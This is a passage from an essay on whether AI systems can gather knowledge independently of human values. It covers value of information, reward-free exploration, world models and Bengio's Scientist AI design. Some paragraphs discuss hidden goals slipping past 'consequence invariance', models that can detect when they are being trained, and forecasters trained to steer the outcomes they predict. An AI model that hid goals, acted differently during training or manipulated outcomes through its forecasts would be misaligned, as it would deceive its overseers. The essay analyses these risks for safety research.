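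Enoch's argument depends on knowing who is more reliable. Trials can test an AI's claims about damp, but its moral record is much harder to check, because people who disagree about *w* will also disagree about which of its past judgements were right. The council's own regrets give at least the council some evidence of how reliable those judgements are.

How much the council has to defer also depends on what the AI tells it. If the council hears only that *w* is 3, it can score a new proposal such as the clinic, but it will not know how to weigh missed school days. If the AI adds that parents in the poorest district lose pay when a child is in hospital, the members can check whether this is true and consider whether it justifies the weight. Heidari and Mohseni make the related point that relying on a human specialist is acceptable because someone in the community then has the understanding,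 and others can question that person.

### Honest brokers and policy pathways

People have long tried to design institutions that report causes and options without choosing between them. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises four roles that the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described for scientists who might advise a government. A pure scientist prefers not to give advice, and a science arbiter is objective but ignores the realities of policy. An issue advocate tries to narrow the range of choice, often to a single option, as Pielke explains in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. An honest broker tries to expand or clarify that range so that decision-makers can narrow it by their own values, according to a definition quoted in Adler's *Devaluing Science* (2007).

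An advocate in the city would campaign for the zone, while an honest broker would set out the zone, the repairs and the clinic, with the effects of each. Pielke thinks open advocacy is healthy in a democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists present their political preferences as pure science. He accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) of this because of assumptions in its analysis.

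The honest broker has a similar problem. *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement*, a blog post by a climate researcher, notes that selecting options in advance inevitably involves value judgements. It summarises Pielke's solution as presenting all the options, but nobody can list them all. A broker who had never thought of the clinic would leave it out without meaning to favour anyone.

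In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) try to deal with this in large environmental assessments. They want researchers to act as mapmakers who explore several "policy pathways", each combining goals with means of reaching them, and policymakers to act as navigators who decide where to go. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, they argue that nobody should treat the goals as fixed while researchers look for means, because learning what the means would do can change people's minds about the goals.

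Edenhofer and Kowarsch imagine governments that want to keep global warming below 2 °C as cheaply as possible, and use carbon taxes and renewable energy subsidies to do it. Energy companies respond by burning a lot of fuel made from crops. Growing the crops changes land use, which releases greenhouse gases, and food becomes more expensive. Governments that had not thought about food now have to add food security to their goals, and might even reconsider the 2 °C limit. The causal findings are a reason to rethink the goals, but they don't settle how large a rise in food prices is worth accepting. Edenhofer and Kowarsch leave that decision to fair democratic procedures.

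They say that the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions already follows this model to some extent. Its 2014 report compared several levels of ambition instead of recommending one. Edenhofer co-chaired the group, so he is partly assessing his own work, but he and Kowarsch are frank about how values enter such assessments:

- **Words.** Assessments use thick terms such as "efficiency", "vulnerability" and "development", which can favour one view of the problem from the start.
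- **The choice of pathways.** Researchers can explore only a few, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power".
- **The discount rate.** This is the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 1 per cent, $1 million of climate damage in 100 years counts as about $370,000 today. At 5 per cent it counts as about $7,600, so a costly measure to prevent it may no longer seem worthwhile.

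The discount rate is the easiest to deal with, because researchers can repeat the calculation at several rates, just as an AI can report the best project for several values of *w*. To reduce bias in the choice of pathways, Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve policymakers and others with a stake in the outcome, and include pathways that reflect opposing political views. Somebody still has to decide whom to involve, and some governments have objected strongly to assessments of policies they have already adopted. An AI could explore thousands of pathways more easily than a panel could, but ministers would read about only a handful, and whoever picked those would have much of the power that Schattschneider described.

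### Choosing what to build

The people affected can sometimes correct a poor set of options, perhaps without understanding the mathematics. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI that plans public services for several districts. Software has verified a proof that no other permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would wait far too long. Their objection is compatible with the proof, which holds only for the requirements the AI was given. Experts can turn the complaint into a new requirement, such as a maximum wait, and use the AI to find out whether any plan meets it and at what cost.

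The asthma projects show how useful this can be. The zone and the clinic would each prevent 120 admissions, so an AI told only to prevent as many as possible could recommend the zone. If residents required at least 50 of the prevented admissions to be in the poorest district, the clinic would qualify with 60, but the zone would not, with only 30. The total would still be 120. If they required at least 65, only the repairs would qualify, and the total would fall to 80. The AI can calculate how much each requirement would reduce the total, and residents can decide whether to accept that reduction.

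Kitcher applies his procedure to how research is used as well as to research agendas. After the results come in, his representatives deliberate again, because new knowledge may have changed what they want. A council that funded research on exhaust to plan a low-emission zone might learn that moving one bus depot would do more good. It should not have to create the zone just because the research was originally meant for it.

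The case for human choice seems stronger when deciding which projects to carry out than when deciding what to study. Different teams can study damp, exhaust and stoves at the same time, and a study that finds nothing useful mostly just wastes money. But the council can afford only one of its projects, and a low-emission zone restricts drivers who voted against it. Estlund's question about what makes someone boss matters more when the choice determines what people may do. Keren also argues that people with a right to their own property should not have to let a majority decide how it is used. By that reasoning, a charity spending its own money could let an AI choose which asthma studies to fund without overriding anyone's vote, though Heidari and Mohseni would still want a named person to answer for the choice.

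Choices about research limit what people can later choose to build, because residents are unlikely to vote for a clinic if nobody has studied what it would do.

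## Whether knowledge can be gathered before the goals are known

The city could avoid this problem if an AI learned whatever might be useful before the residents chose their goals. Weber and Kitcher both tied the choice of topic to people's interests, but if an AI could decide what to learn without any goal, the questions as well as the answers could be independent of values. Results in decision theory and in learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, show when this is possible and what it requires.

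### What a study is worth to the council

The value of information is how much better you would expect to do, by your own goal, if you saw the result before deciding than if you decided now.

Suppose each of the city's projects is equally likely, independently of the other, to do twice the good stated earlier or none. The council can afford one study, which will show whether one of the projects works. If *w* is 1, the zone will score 240 or 0, an average of 120, and the repairs 160 or 0, an average of 80. Without a study, the council would choose the zone and expect a score of 120.

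If it studies the zone, half the time it learns that the zone works and gets 240. The other half, it switches to the repairs, which still average 80. The average is 160, so the study is worth 40. If it studies the repairs instead, half the time it switches to them and gets 160, and half the time it keeps the zone and expects 120. That averages 140, so this study is worth 20.

| Weight *w* | Expected score without a study | Value of studying the zone | Value of studying the repairs |
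| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 105 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 4 | 290 | 65 | 105 |
| 20 | 1,410 | 0 | 345 |

At *w* = 2, both the better study and the better project change. At a weight of 0.5, studying the repairs is worthless because even if they worked, they would score 90, less than the 105 the council already expects from the zone. The weight doesn't affect what either study would find, but it determines whether the finding could change the council's choice and how much that would matter.

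Medical researchers can use the same calculation to decide when a trial has enough patients. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) defines the value of enrolling the next group as the expected utility of deciding after seeing their results, minus the expected utility of deciding now. Enrolment should stop once this value falls below the cost per patient. The calculation needs a utility function, which might weigh a drug's benefits against its toxicity.

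The calculation also needs a list of options. The LessWrong post *value of information four examples* points out that when someone is choosing a career, specifying the options is probably harder than picking one. Similarly, the council could not have calculated what it would gain from the asthma clinic until somebody had the idea for it.

### When one study is better for everyone

Some studies are better than others whatever the goal. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when this is so. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone with its result can do at least as well as someone with the other's result. He compared this with a condition that does not mention decisions, namely that the second experiment is a degraded copy of the first. This means that anyone with the first result can imitate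 the second by adding random noise, without learning anything more about the world.

Suppose one study of the zone gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a cheaper one 80 per cent. A council with the better study can imitate the cheaper one by reversing its answer at random one time in eight, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. It can then decide as it would have with the cheaper study, so the better study is at least as good for every council, leaving aside cost.

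It is harder to prove the converse, that if one experiment is at least as good as another for everyone, the second must be a degraded copy of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for cases with only two possible states of the world, but did not know whether it held in general. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with extending the result to all experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and removed that restriction. The theorem implies that if neither of two experiments is a degraded copy of the other, each is strictly better for somebody.

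Most pairs of experiments are like this. No amount of noise turns a result about the zone into a result about the repairs. Even two tests of the same claim may not be comparable. Suppose it is equally likely that damp causes asthma and that it does not, and the council can choose between two tests:

- The strict test never blames damp wrongly, but it misses half of real effects.
- The sensitive test never misses a real effect, but it blames harmless damp half the time.

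As before, a council that would lend out dehumidifiers has a loss of 1 if it wrongly blames damp and 9 if it wrongly rules it out. These losses are reversed for a council that would demolish the flats.

| | Value to the council with dehumidifiers | Value to the council planning demolition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict test | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sensitive test | 0.25 | 0 |

The first council would lend dehumidifiers without any test, so only proof that damp is harmless could change its mind, and only the sensitive test can provide that proof. The second would demolish the flats only if it was nearly certain that damp was to blame, which only the strict test can show. An AI that did not know a council's plans could not say which test was better for it, even though everyone agrees on the question.

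### When better data do harm

Blackwell's guarantee assumes that whoever receives the data will make the best use of them, as judged by the person choosing the experiment. Researchers who publish data for others cannot rely on this. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) analyses cases in which other people act on the data by their own rules, such as a regulator's fixed statistical test.

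Suppose a researcher thinks, as above, that wrongly demolishing the flats would be nine times as bad as wrongly leaving them standing. She would demolish only if the probability that damp causes asthma were above 0.9, but the council will demolish if it is above 0.5. The probability is now 0.4, so the council will leave the flats standing. If wrongly leaving them counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm by her standards is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A new study would move the probability to 0.7 or 0.1 with equal probability. At 0.7 the council would demolish, with an expected harm of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, and at 0.1 it would leave the flats, with an expected harm of 0.1. The average is 1.4, so she expects the study to make things worse.

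Iqbal and Rainforth prove that, under a rule that depends only on the probabilities, more informative data never hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. Concavity means that the expected loss at the average of two sets of probabilities is never lower than the average of the expected losses at each. The council's rule fails this condition because its expected loss jumps once the probability passes 0.5.

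A researcher who does not know who will use her data can average over the rules they might follow. Iqbal and Rainforth let her weight each group of users by how much she cares about its actions. Or she can guard against the worst case. Either way, she relies on her own view of which outcomes are bad. An AI without such a view could publish its data and let others use them well or badly, but it would need some other basis for choosing what to collect.

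### Measuring information without a decision

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed one in 1956. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, was interested in research whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He borrowed Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, which in bits is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possible answers to a question, and *p* is the probability of each. Two equally likely answers give an entropy of one bit, and a known answer gives zero. The information in an experiment is how much the researcher expects it to reduce her entropy, so the measure depends on the probabilities she starts with but not on what she will do.

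Each of the city's two studies settles a question with two equally likely answers, so each yields exactly one bit at every value of *w*, and Lindley's measure cannot rank them. It also cannot rank the strict and sensitive tests, which each yield about 0.31 bits, although each council has good reason to prefer one test over the other.

The measure can also rank a useless study above a useful one. A survey that shows which of eight equally likely neighbourhoods has the most damp would yield three bits, but it would be worth nothing to a council that has to repair all of them or none. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, constructs problems in which the most informative inquiry has an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one. He also proves that if the possible losses are bounded and depend only on one unknown, an inquiry that yields little information about that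 unknown cannot be worth much. An AI could therefore use Lindley's measure to reject some inquiries, but not to choose the best of those left.

The neighbourhood survey seems a silly choice because it gives information about the wrong thing, but researchers can apply Lindley's formula to whatever question they choose. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) observes that researchers can define information gain for almost any quantity of interest and treat other unknowns as nuisance parameters, which the model needs but the researcher is not trying to learn about.

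The best experiment can depend on which quantity a researcher wants to learn about. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) gives an example with two unknowns and an experimental setting that can take any value from 0 to 1. The researcher should choose 1 to learn about only the first unknown, but ½ to learn about both. In engineering, the quantity of interest may be a risk that depends on many parameters. *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest* (2026), which applies its method to the rolling of ships, shows that an experiment can never yield more information about such a quantity than about all the parameters together. An engineer who maximised information about all the parameters might learn a lot about ones that hardly affect the risk.

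Counting every unknown equally would not be neutral, because the result would depend on how somebody had divided them up. If the success of the repairs is a separate question in each of eight neighbourhoods, a complete study of the repairs yields eight bits and a study of the zone still yields one. A modeller who had described housing in much more detail than traffic would have sent the AI to study housing.

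Lindley's measure is also the value of information for one particular goal. Suppose a forecaster must give a probability for each possible answer, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. Tuisov proves that the value of an experiment to her is exactly its information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the measure in the same way. Iqbal and Rainforth make the general point that choosing a measure of uncertainty implicitly means choosing a set of decision problems that go with it.

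A defender of the separation claim can accept this goal, because accurate forecasting is a cognitive value. But the forecaster still has to decide what to forecast, and valuing accuracy doesn't settle whether to forecast asthma or the number of "e"s in a library. Statisticians have not settled on a single measure of information either, as *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) noted. And if there is a decision to make, ignoring it when choosing data leads to worse results. In the experiments of *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024), a method that chose data with the later decision in mind significantly outperformed methods that did not.

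### What it costs to prepare for any goal

Another way to avoid choosing a goal is to learn enough for all of them. In the city, this means paying for both studies. At *w* = 1, a council that studied both projects could expect a score of 160, no more than if it had studied only the zone. At *w* = 4, it could expect 395, no more than if it had studied only the repairs. A council that knows its weight needs only one study, so being ready for any weight costs exactly twice as much here.

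Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much exploration this takes in a much more general problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step it is in one of *S* states, chooses one of *A* actions and moves to another state with probabilities it does not know at first. After *H* steps the episode ends and it starts again. Normally the agent receives rewards as it goes, and these define its goal.

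Jin and colleagues withhold the rewards while the agent explores, so it records only where each action takes it. The agent then has to stop exploring and receives a reward function, which may be chosen to make its task as hard as possible. It must use its records to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected reward is within a small margin *ε* of the best possible.

Their algorithm explores by setting itself artificial goals:

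- For each state and each step of an episode, it pretends that reaching that state at that step is the only thing that brings a reward, and learns policies for getting there.
- It then picks among all these policies at random, follows them and records what happens.
- From the records it estimates the probability of each move.
- Once it has a real reward function, it plans as if these estimates were correct.

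Some states are so hard to reach that the agent could never collect enough data about them. The algorithm can ignore these, because a state that no policy is likely to reach makes little difference to any goal. Jin and colleagues call the remaining states "significant". Significance in this sense depends only on which states the agent can reach, unlike Kitcher's.

If we ignore logarithms and smaller terms, the algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to *H*⁵*S*²*A*/*ε*². Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least some multiple of *H*²*S*²*A*/*ε*² episodes. An agent given its reward function from the start needs only about *H*²*SA*/*ε*². Preparing for any goal therefore multiplies the number of episodes by at least about *S*.

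An agent with one known goal needs to know how good the result of each action is on average, which is one number for each state and action. An agent that might receive any goal needs the probability of moving to every possible next state, which is up to *S* numbers for each state and action, where *S* is the number of possible states. A city described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible states, so preparing for any goal could take about 1,000 times as much exploration as preparing for one.

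The first bounds left the dependence on *H* uncertain, and later researchers reduced it. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents an algorithm that reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward function. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes that improvement and a further one. Both algorithms still need a number of episodes that grows with *S*², as the lower bound requires.

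An agent needs far fewer episodes of exploration if the list of possible goals is limited. Jin and colleagues' lower bound assumes that the agent must be ready for every reward function, and they asked whether fewer episodes might be enough for a single function that is fixed in advance but hidden. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* cites an algorithm for an agent that must plan for only *N* reward functions. The number of episodes then grows with *S* × log *N* instead of *S*². With 1,024 states and a million possible goals, log *N* is about 14, so constants aside, exploration would take roughly 14 times as long as for one known goal, compared with about 1,000 times as long if the agent had to be ready for every reward function.

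It also helps if the world has a simple structure. The result in the title of *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) is for linear Markov decision processes, in which the effects of actions depend linearly on a fixed set of features. But the usual definition also requires the rewards to be linear in those features, which limits the possible goals. Similarly, the council's possible goals differ only in *w*, so all of them can be assessed with two estimates for each project, of admissions prevented inside and outside the poorest district. Remaining neutral about *w* therefore requires little data, but far more would be needed to stay neutral about whether to count admissions, missed school days or the income of van drivers, and in practice somebody has to shorten the list of outcomes.

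### Which simplified model to keep

Even with unlimited data, an AI may not have room for a complete model of its environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it should then choose a model based on how the model will be used. Their principle concerns the Bellman update, a calculation that agents repeat when planning. To improve its estimate of how good a state is, the agent adds the immediate reward of an action to the estimated value of the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value estimates if they produce the same updates for all of them. An agent that will use only the policies and value estimates in that set loses nothing by choosing the simpler model.

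The city's equations show how the choice can depend on the goal. Subtracting the poorest district's equation, 10 + 5 × Exhaust + 14 × Damp, from the city's leaves 190 + 15 × Exhaust + 2 × Damp for admissions from elsewhere. An AI that can keep only one of the two causes should keep damp if the council cares about the poorest district, since otherwise it would overlook the 70 admissions there that the repairs would prevent. If the council cares about the rest of the city, the AI should keep exhaust, and would overlook only the 10 admissions that the repairs would prevent there.

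Developers often train a model to fit the observed data as closely as possible and consider its use later. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can fail even when a perfectly adequate simple model is available, because a different model may fit best overall. They think their principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that building a model without regard to its eventual use may waste effort on irrelevant aspects of the environment. The idea is now common, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

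None of this makes the truth about causes depend on goals. Grimm and colleagues show that a perfect model of the environment is adequate for every set of policies and value estimates. As the set grows, fewer models remain adequate, until only the perfect one is left. So an AI with enough capacity could give everyone the same model, but an AI with less capacity has to leave something out, and it needs to know what people will use the model for to choose well what to omit.

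### What an agent with many goals has to know

If only the true model can serve every goal, an agent that achieves many different goals should have learned something close to that model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives goals made up of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

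Richens and colleagues show how to recover the environment's probabilities just by watching what such an agent does. They give it goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and its first action shows which way it is pursuing. A competent agent will usually pursue the one that is more likely to succeed. By varying the two alternatives and noting when the agent switches, an observer can work out the probability *P* that a given action leads to a given state. The error is at most

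√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If an agent always does as well as possible on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the method estimates a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. It is equally accurate for an agent that does only half as well as possible if the goals have up to 101 sub-goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked even for agents that failed completely at some goals, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

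The theorem does not apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead, which can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. The proof also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), judging by its title, extends the result to agents that cannot. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses its model to plan, only that its behaviour contains the information.

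This supports the separation claim in one respect. If two agents learned to pursue very different sets of goals, and both sets were varied enough, the agents would contain nearly the same model, and somebody could extract it and use it for a third set. Rare events are an exception. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, the error for the first agent above can be as large as 0.006, six times the probability. The agent could treat the accident as impossible and still do well at everything it had to do. Its knowledge of accidents would therefore depend on whether its goals had ever required it to take them into account.

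The model may also lack some of what a causal explanation needs. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing how variables it observes at the same moment affect one another. For example, it could know exactly what each kind of repair does to damp and mould without knowing whether the damp produces the mould. It would need to know this if the environment changed, say because tenants began using a spray that kills mould directly. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that agents must have learned a causal model if they adapt to enough such changes.

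## AI systems designed to explain without pursuing goals

If agents with very different goals have to learn much the same causal model, developers might try to build the model without the agent. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed one version of this idea, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. The same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool that works out options and shows them to people, as Google Maps shows a driver a route. But an oracle could still have goals and give whatever answers served them, so work on oracles concentrated on how to confine a superintelligent system once it existed.

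The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train a system that never acquires goals. He and his colleagues proposed this system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is now developing the idea. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives a non-technical overview, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal design.

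### From records to an answer

Suppose the council asks how likely it is that repairing the damp homes would prevent at least 50 admissions a year. To build a system that can answer, developers first rewrite the training data so that each record states either something measured, computed or proved, or who said what and when. An air-quality reading would go in as a fact. A landlord's claim that his flats are dry would go in as "the landlord said in March that his flats are dry", which is true even if the flats are wet. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the similar example of a company that calls its product safe. Without this step, a system trained on thousands of such claims might learn to repeat them.

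The system treats the claim that the flats are dry as a hypothesis. It looks for causal models that could account for all the records. It starts by treating simpler models as more probable, then shifts probability towards those that explain the data better. Damp flats might explain the tenants' complaints, the doctors' notes and the landlord's reluctance to admit inspectors, so one fact about the flats could replace many separate facts about what people say.

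The system cannot average over every possible theory, so it concentrates on a few. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that may bear on the question, and another, the Predictor, estimates how probable they are and what follows from them. For example, the Explainer might propose "most of the damp is mould". The Predictor might give this a probability of 0.5, and give the repairs a 0.9 chance of preventing 50 admissions if it is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. The answer would then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The system can show the council the hypothesis about mould along with the answer.

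The data records value judgements as things people said. For example, "Torture is wrong" becomes a record that a certain person said torture is wrong. People can accept that record whatever they believe about the nature of moral claims. Bengio and colleagues add that if moral claims are true or false, nothing guarantees that the system would identify the true ones.

### Why its designers say it has no goals

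Bengio and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how goal-directed it is, and what actions it can take. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few available actions and no goals of its own.

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A system trained to classify cases as accurately as possible has no such preference, but giving errors on one class twice the weight in training would create one. The extra weight distorts the probabilities the system reports, as the heavier penalty for missed hazards did.

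The main safeguard is "consequence invariance", which means that developers never reward, penalise or select a system because of the effects of its answers. The system learns from a fixed set of records. If the council acts on an answer, developers may add the results to the data for a later system but may not use them to correct the current one. The system can still predict what effects its answers would have.

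Under the formal definition of consequence invariance, if two futures are equally likely under the system's starting assumptions, swapping them must also swap the system's predictions. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the system's forecasts influence which way it goes. A consequence-invariant system cannot steer the marker to a point five steps to the right, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards the point five steps to the left. But it could keep the marker near the middle, because swapping left and right leaves the middle where it is. The definition therefore excludes some hidden goals but not all of them, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

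They also argue that a system could cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors, which would be extremely rare among randomly initialised systems and which nothing in training would favour. Under their theorem, the probability of ending up with a dangerous system is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous systems, before training, in any group of systems with similar overall error. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If these were one in a billion and 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number directly in practice, so for now the theorem identifies what developers would need to establish but can't be used to measure how safe the system would be.

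### What LawZero has built and measured

The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper states requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating the components at increasing scales, and that getting a system to work out accurately what would happen if it gave a different answer is still an open problem. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* described the formal argument as resting on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee".

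LawZero's research list includes no results from a working Scientist AI, but it does include an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used one kind during training and sometimes use the other when a model is running, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That ability would be useful to a system that already had a hidden goal, but the experiment does not test whether training can avoid producing such a goal.

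### Where people still decide what is important

Even if the system worked perfectly, people would have to judge at each step what is important. The designers acknowledge most of these judgements in some form.

| Step | A judgement in the city's case | What the designers say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Whether to record missed school days as well as admissions | Bengio and colleagues assume that the data are informative and that nobody has selected them to steer outcomes |
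| Training | How much accuracy about asthma matters compared with accuracy about other things | They require a minimum weight for questions about safety |
| Asking questions | Whether to ask about repairs, a clinic or van drivers' incomes | Fornasiere and colleagues think human interests rightly shape science |
| Running experiments | Whether to test the repairs or the zone first | They say the system neither runs experiments nor seeks new evidence |
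| Vetting actions | What counts as harm, and how much risk to accept | Bengio and colleagues leave both to people |

Data can meet the designers' condition and still cover some subjects better than others. If the city had ten hospital records for every school record, the system might give precise answers about hospital admissions and vague ones about missed school days. Both kinds of answer could be honest, but the council might find the vague ones easier to ignore.

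The training weights raise a similar problem. With unlimited computing power they would make no difference, because the only way to eliminate every error is to give the right probability for every question. With limited power, giving more weight to questions about asthma will tend to improve the answers about asthma and worsen others. The weights affect which questions the system answers well, but they don't favour any particular answer. This is therefore less serious than counting errors on one class double, which would distort the answer even with unlimited power.

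Values have the most direct influence when people use the answers to vet actions. In the 2025 proposal, the system estimates how likely an action is to cause various harms, and allows or blocks it according to "our risk tolerances". The 2026 paper calls the definition of harm a "normative decision" that people should make, and does not claim to settle whether designers would choose the right one. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, notes that the 2025 paper does not explicitly define what the world model covers, and argues that vetting actions requires modelling both human society and the physical world. Such a model would have to predict what drivers and tenants care about, but it could do so without endorsing it.

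Choosing a scale for measuring risk also involves a judgement. In the 2026 design, the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 40 to 50 per cent adds about 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would block the first answer and release the second, although the second raises the probability of the same harm by ten percentage points rather than one. A council that could block only one of them and wanted to minimise the expected number of harmed children would block the second.

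The rule also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, though Bengio and colleagues recognise that it is not always cautious. For example, withholding a warning about damp could leave children ill.

LawZero's founding announcement says that "the protection of human joy and endeavour" should guide every frontier AI system above all else. In Scientist AI, this principle could guide how people define harm and whom they allow to use the system, but it must not influence the Predictor's probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure that AI can handle the responsibility that comes with having interests. They do not want human scientists to be equally detached.

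### Whether inquiry needs a goal

The most serious objection is that to explain the world well, researchers have to choose what to observe next and which ideas to work through, as well as interpret data that someone else has supplied. It is hard to see how they could make these choices efficiently without something that works as a goal. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) accordingly describe a robot scientist as a system with "agency to test hypotheses" in real experiments.

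Some developers openly build in a judgement about which goals matter. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes Albert, a system that tries to discover laws by experiment. One component makes initial observations, a second proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third, the Director, chooses the most useful hypothesis to test next. Usefulness depends on a goal, which here is discovering the laws. Krenn, a professor of machine learning in science, wants researchers to go further and turn aims such as curiosity, surprise and interest into objectives that a computer can calculate.

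Scientist AI makes no observations of its own, so it does not have to choose what to observe. If two theories fit all past data equally well, it averages their predictions. Suppose one theory predicts that the repairs would prevent 160 admissions, the other predicts that they would prevent none, and both are equally probable. The system would give an expected figure of 80 and have no goal of finding out which theory was right, whereas a human scientist's job would be to find out.

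The 2025 paper argues that people can still use the system's probabilities to design experiments. A researcher could ask what each theory predicts for a trial in 200 homes, then calculate how much the result would reduce her uncertainty about the repairs. She would have to decide herself that she wanted to learn about the repairs, since measures of information don't determine which subject to study.

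Leaving people to choose what to compute is harder, because the system makes that choice every time it uses the Explainer. If the Explainer had not proposed mould, the council might have received an answer of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Training teaches the Explainer to propose statements that are relevant to a question. This works rather like a goal, but the goal is to answer someone else's question accurately.

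Defenders of the design can therefore reply that accuracy is not a goal about the world. A system trained to explain a fixed set of records can do better only by changing its predictions, because it cannot change the records, whereas a system built to reduce the number of children in hospital could pursue that goal by changing the city.

Forecasts that affect what they forecast are a good test of this reply. Suppose the council has created the low-emission zone and asks how likely it is to survive a vote next year. If the AI gives a probability of 0.9, garages will invest in cleaner vans, opposition will fade and the probability will be 0.9. If it gives 0.4, garages will not invest and the probability will be 0.4. Both forecasts would be accurate. But if developers waited for the vote and penalised the AI by the square of its error, the expected penalty would be 0.09 for the first forecast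 and 0.24 for the second. Although its developers rewarded only accuracy, an AI trained this way on many such votes would learn to give the forecast that made the zone more likely to survive.

The reply therefore works only if developers measure accuracy against fixed records, as the Scientist AI design requires. Even then, somebody has to decide which of the two accurate forecasts to publish. In the 2026 paper, separate code makes this choice using explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the forecast that is least committal about the future, which here would be 0.4. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for the probability in an imagined world where the system does not exist or has no influence. The designers' choice of rule could affect whether the zone survives, and they cannot make that choice on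 accuracy alone.

Users could also add a goal themselves. The 2025 paper warns that someone could ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out its suggestion, feed back the results and ask again. The whole arrangement would then be an agent, even though the Predictor still had no preferences. If the goal was to learn as much as possible about asthma and the suggestions were experiments, the arrangement would work much like Albert. LawZero says it is already researching agentic extensions of its system. The Predictor in such an extension could estimate impartially what each experiment would show, but whoever wrote the rule for choosing experiments would decide whether to study damp, exhaust or stoves first.

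## AI systems that propose research questions

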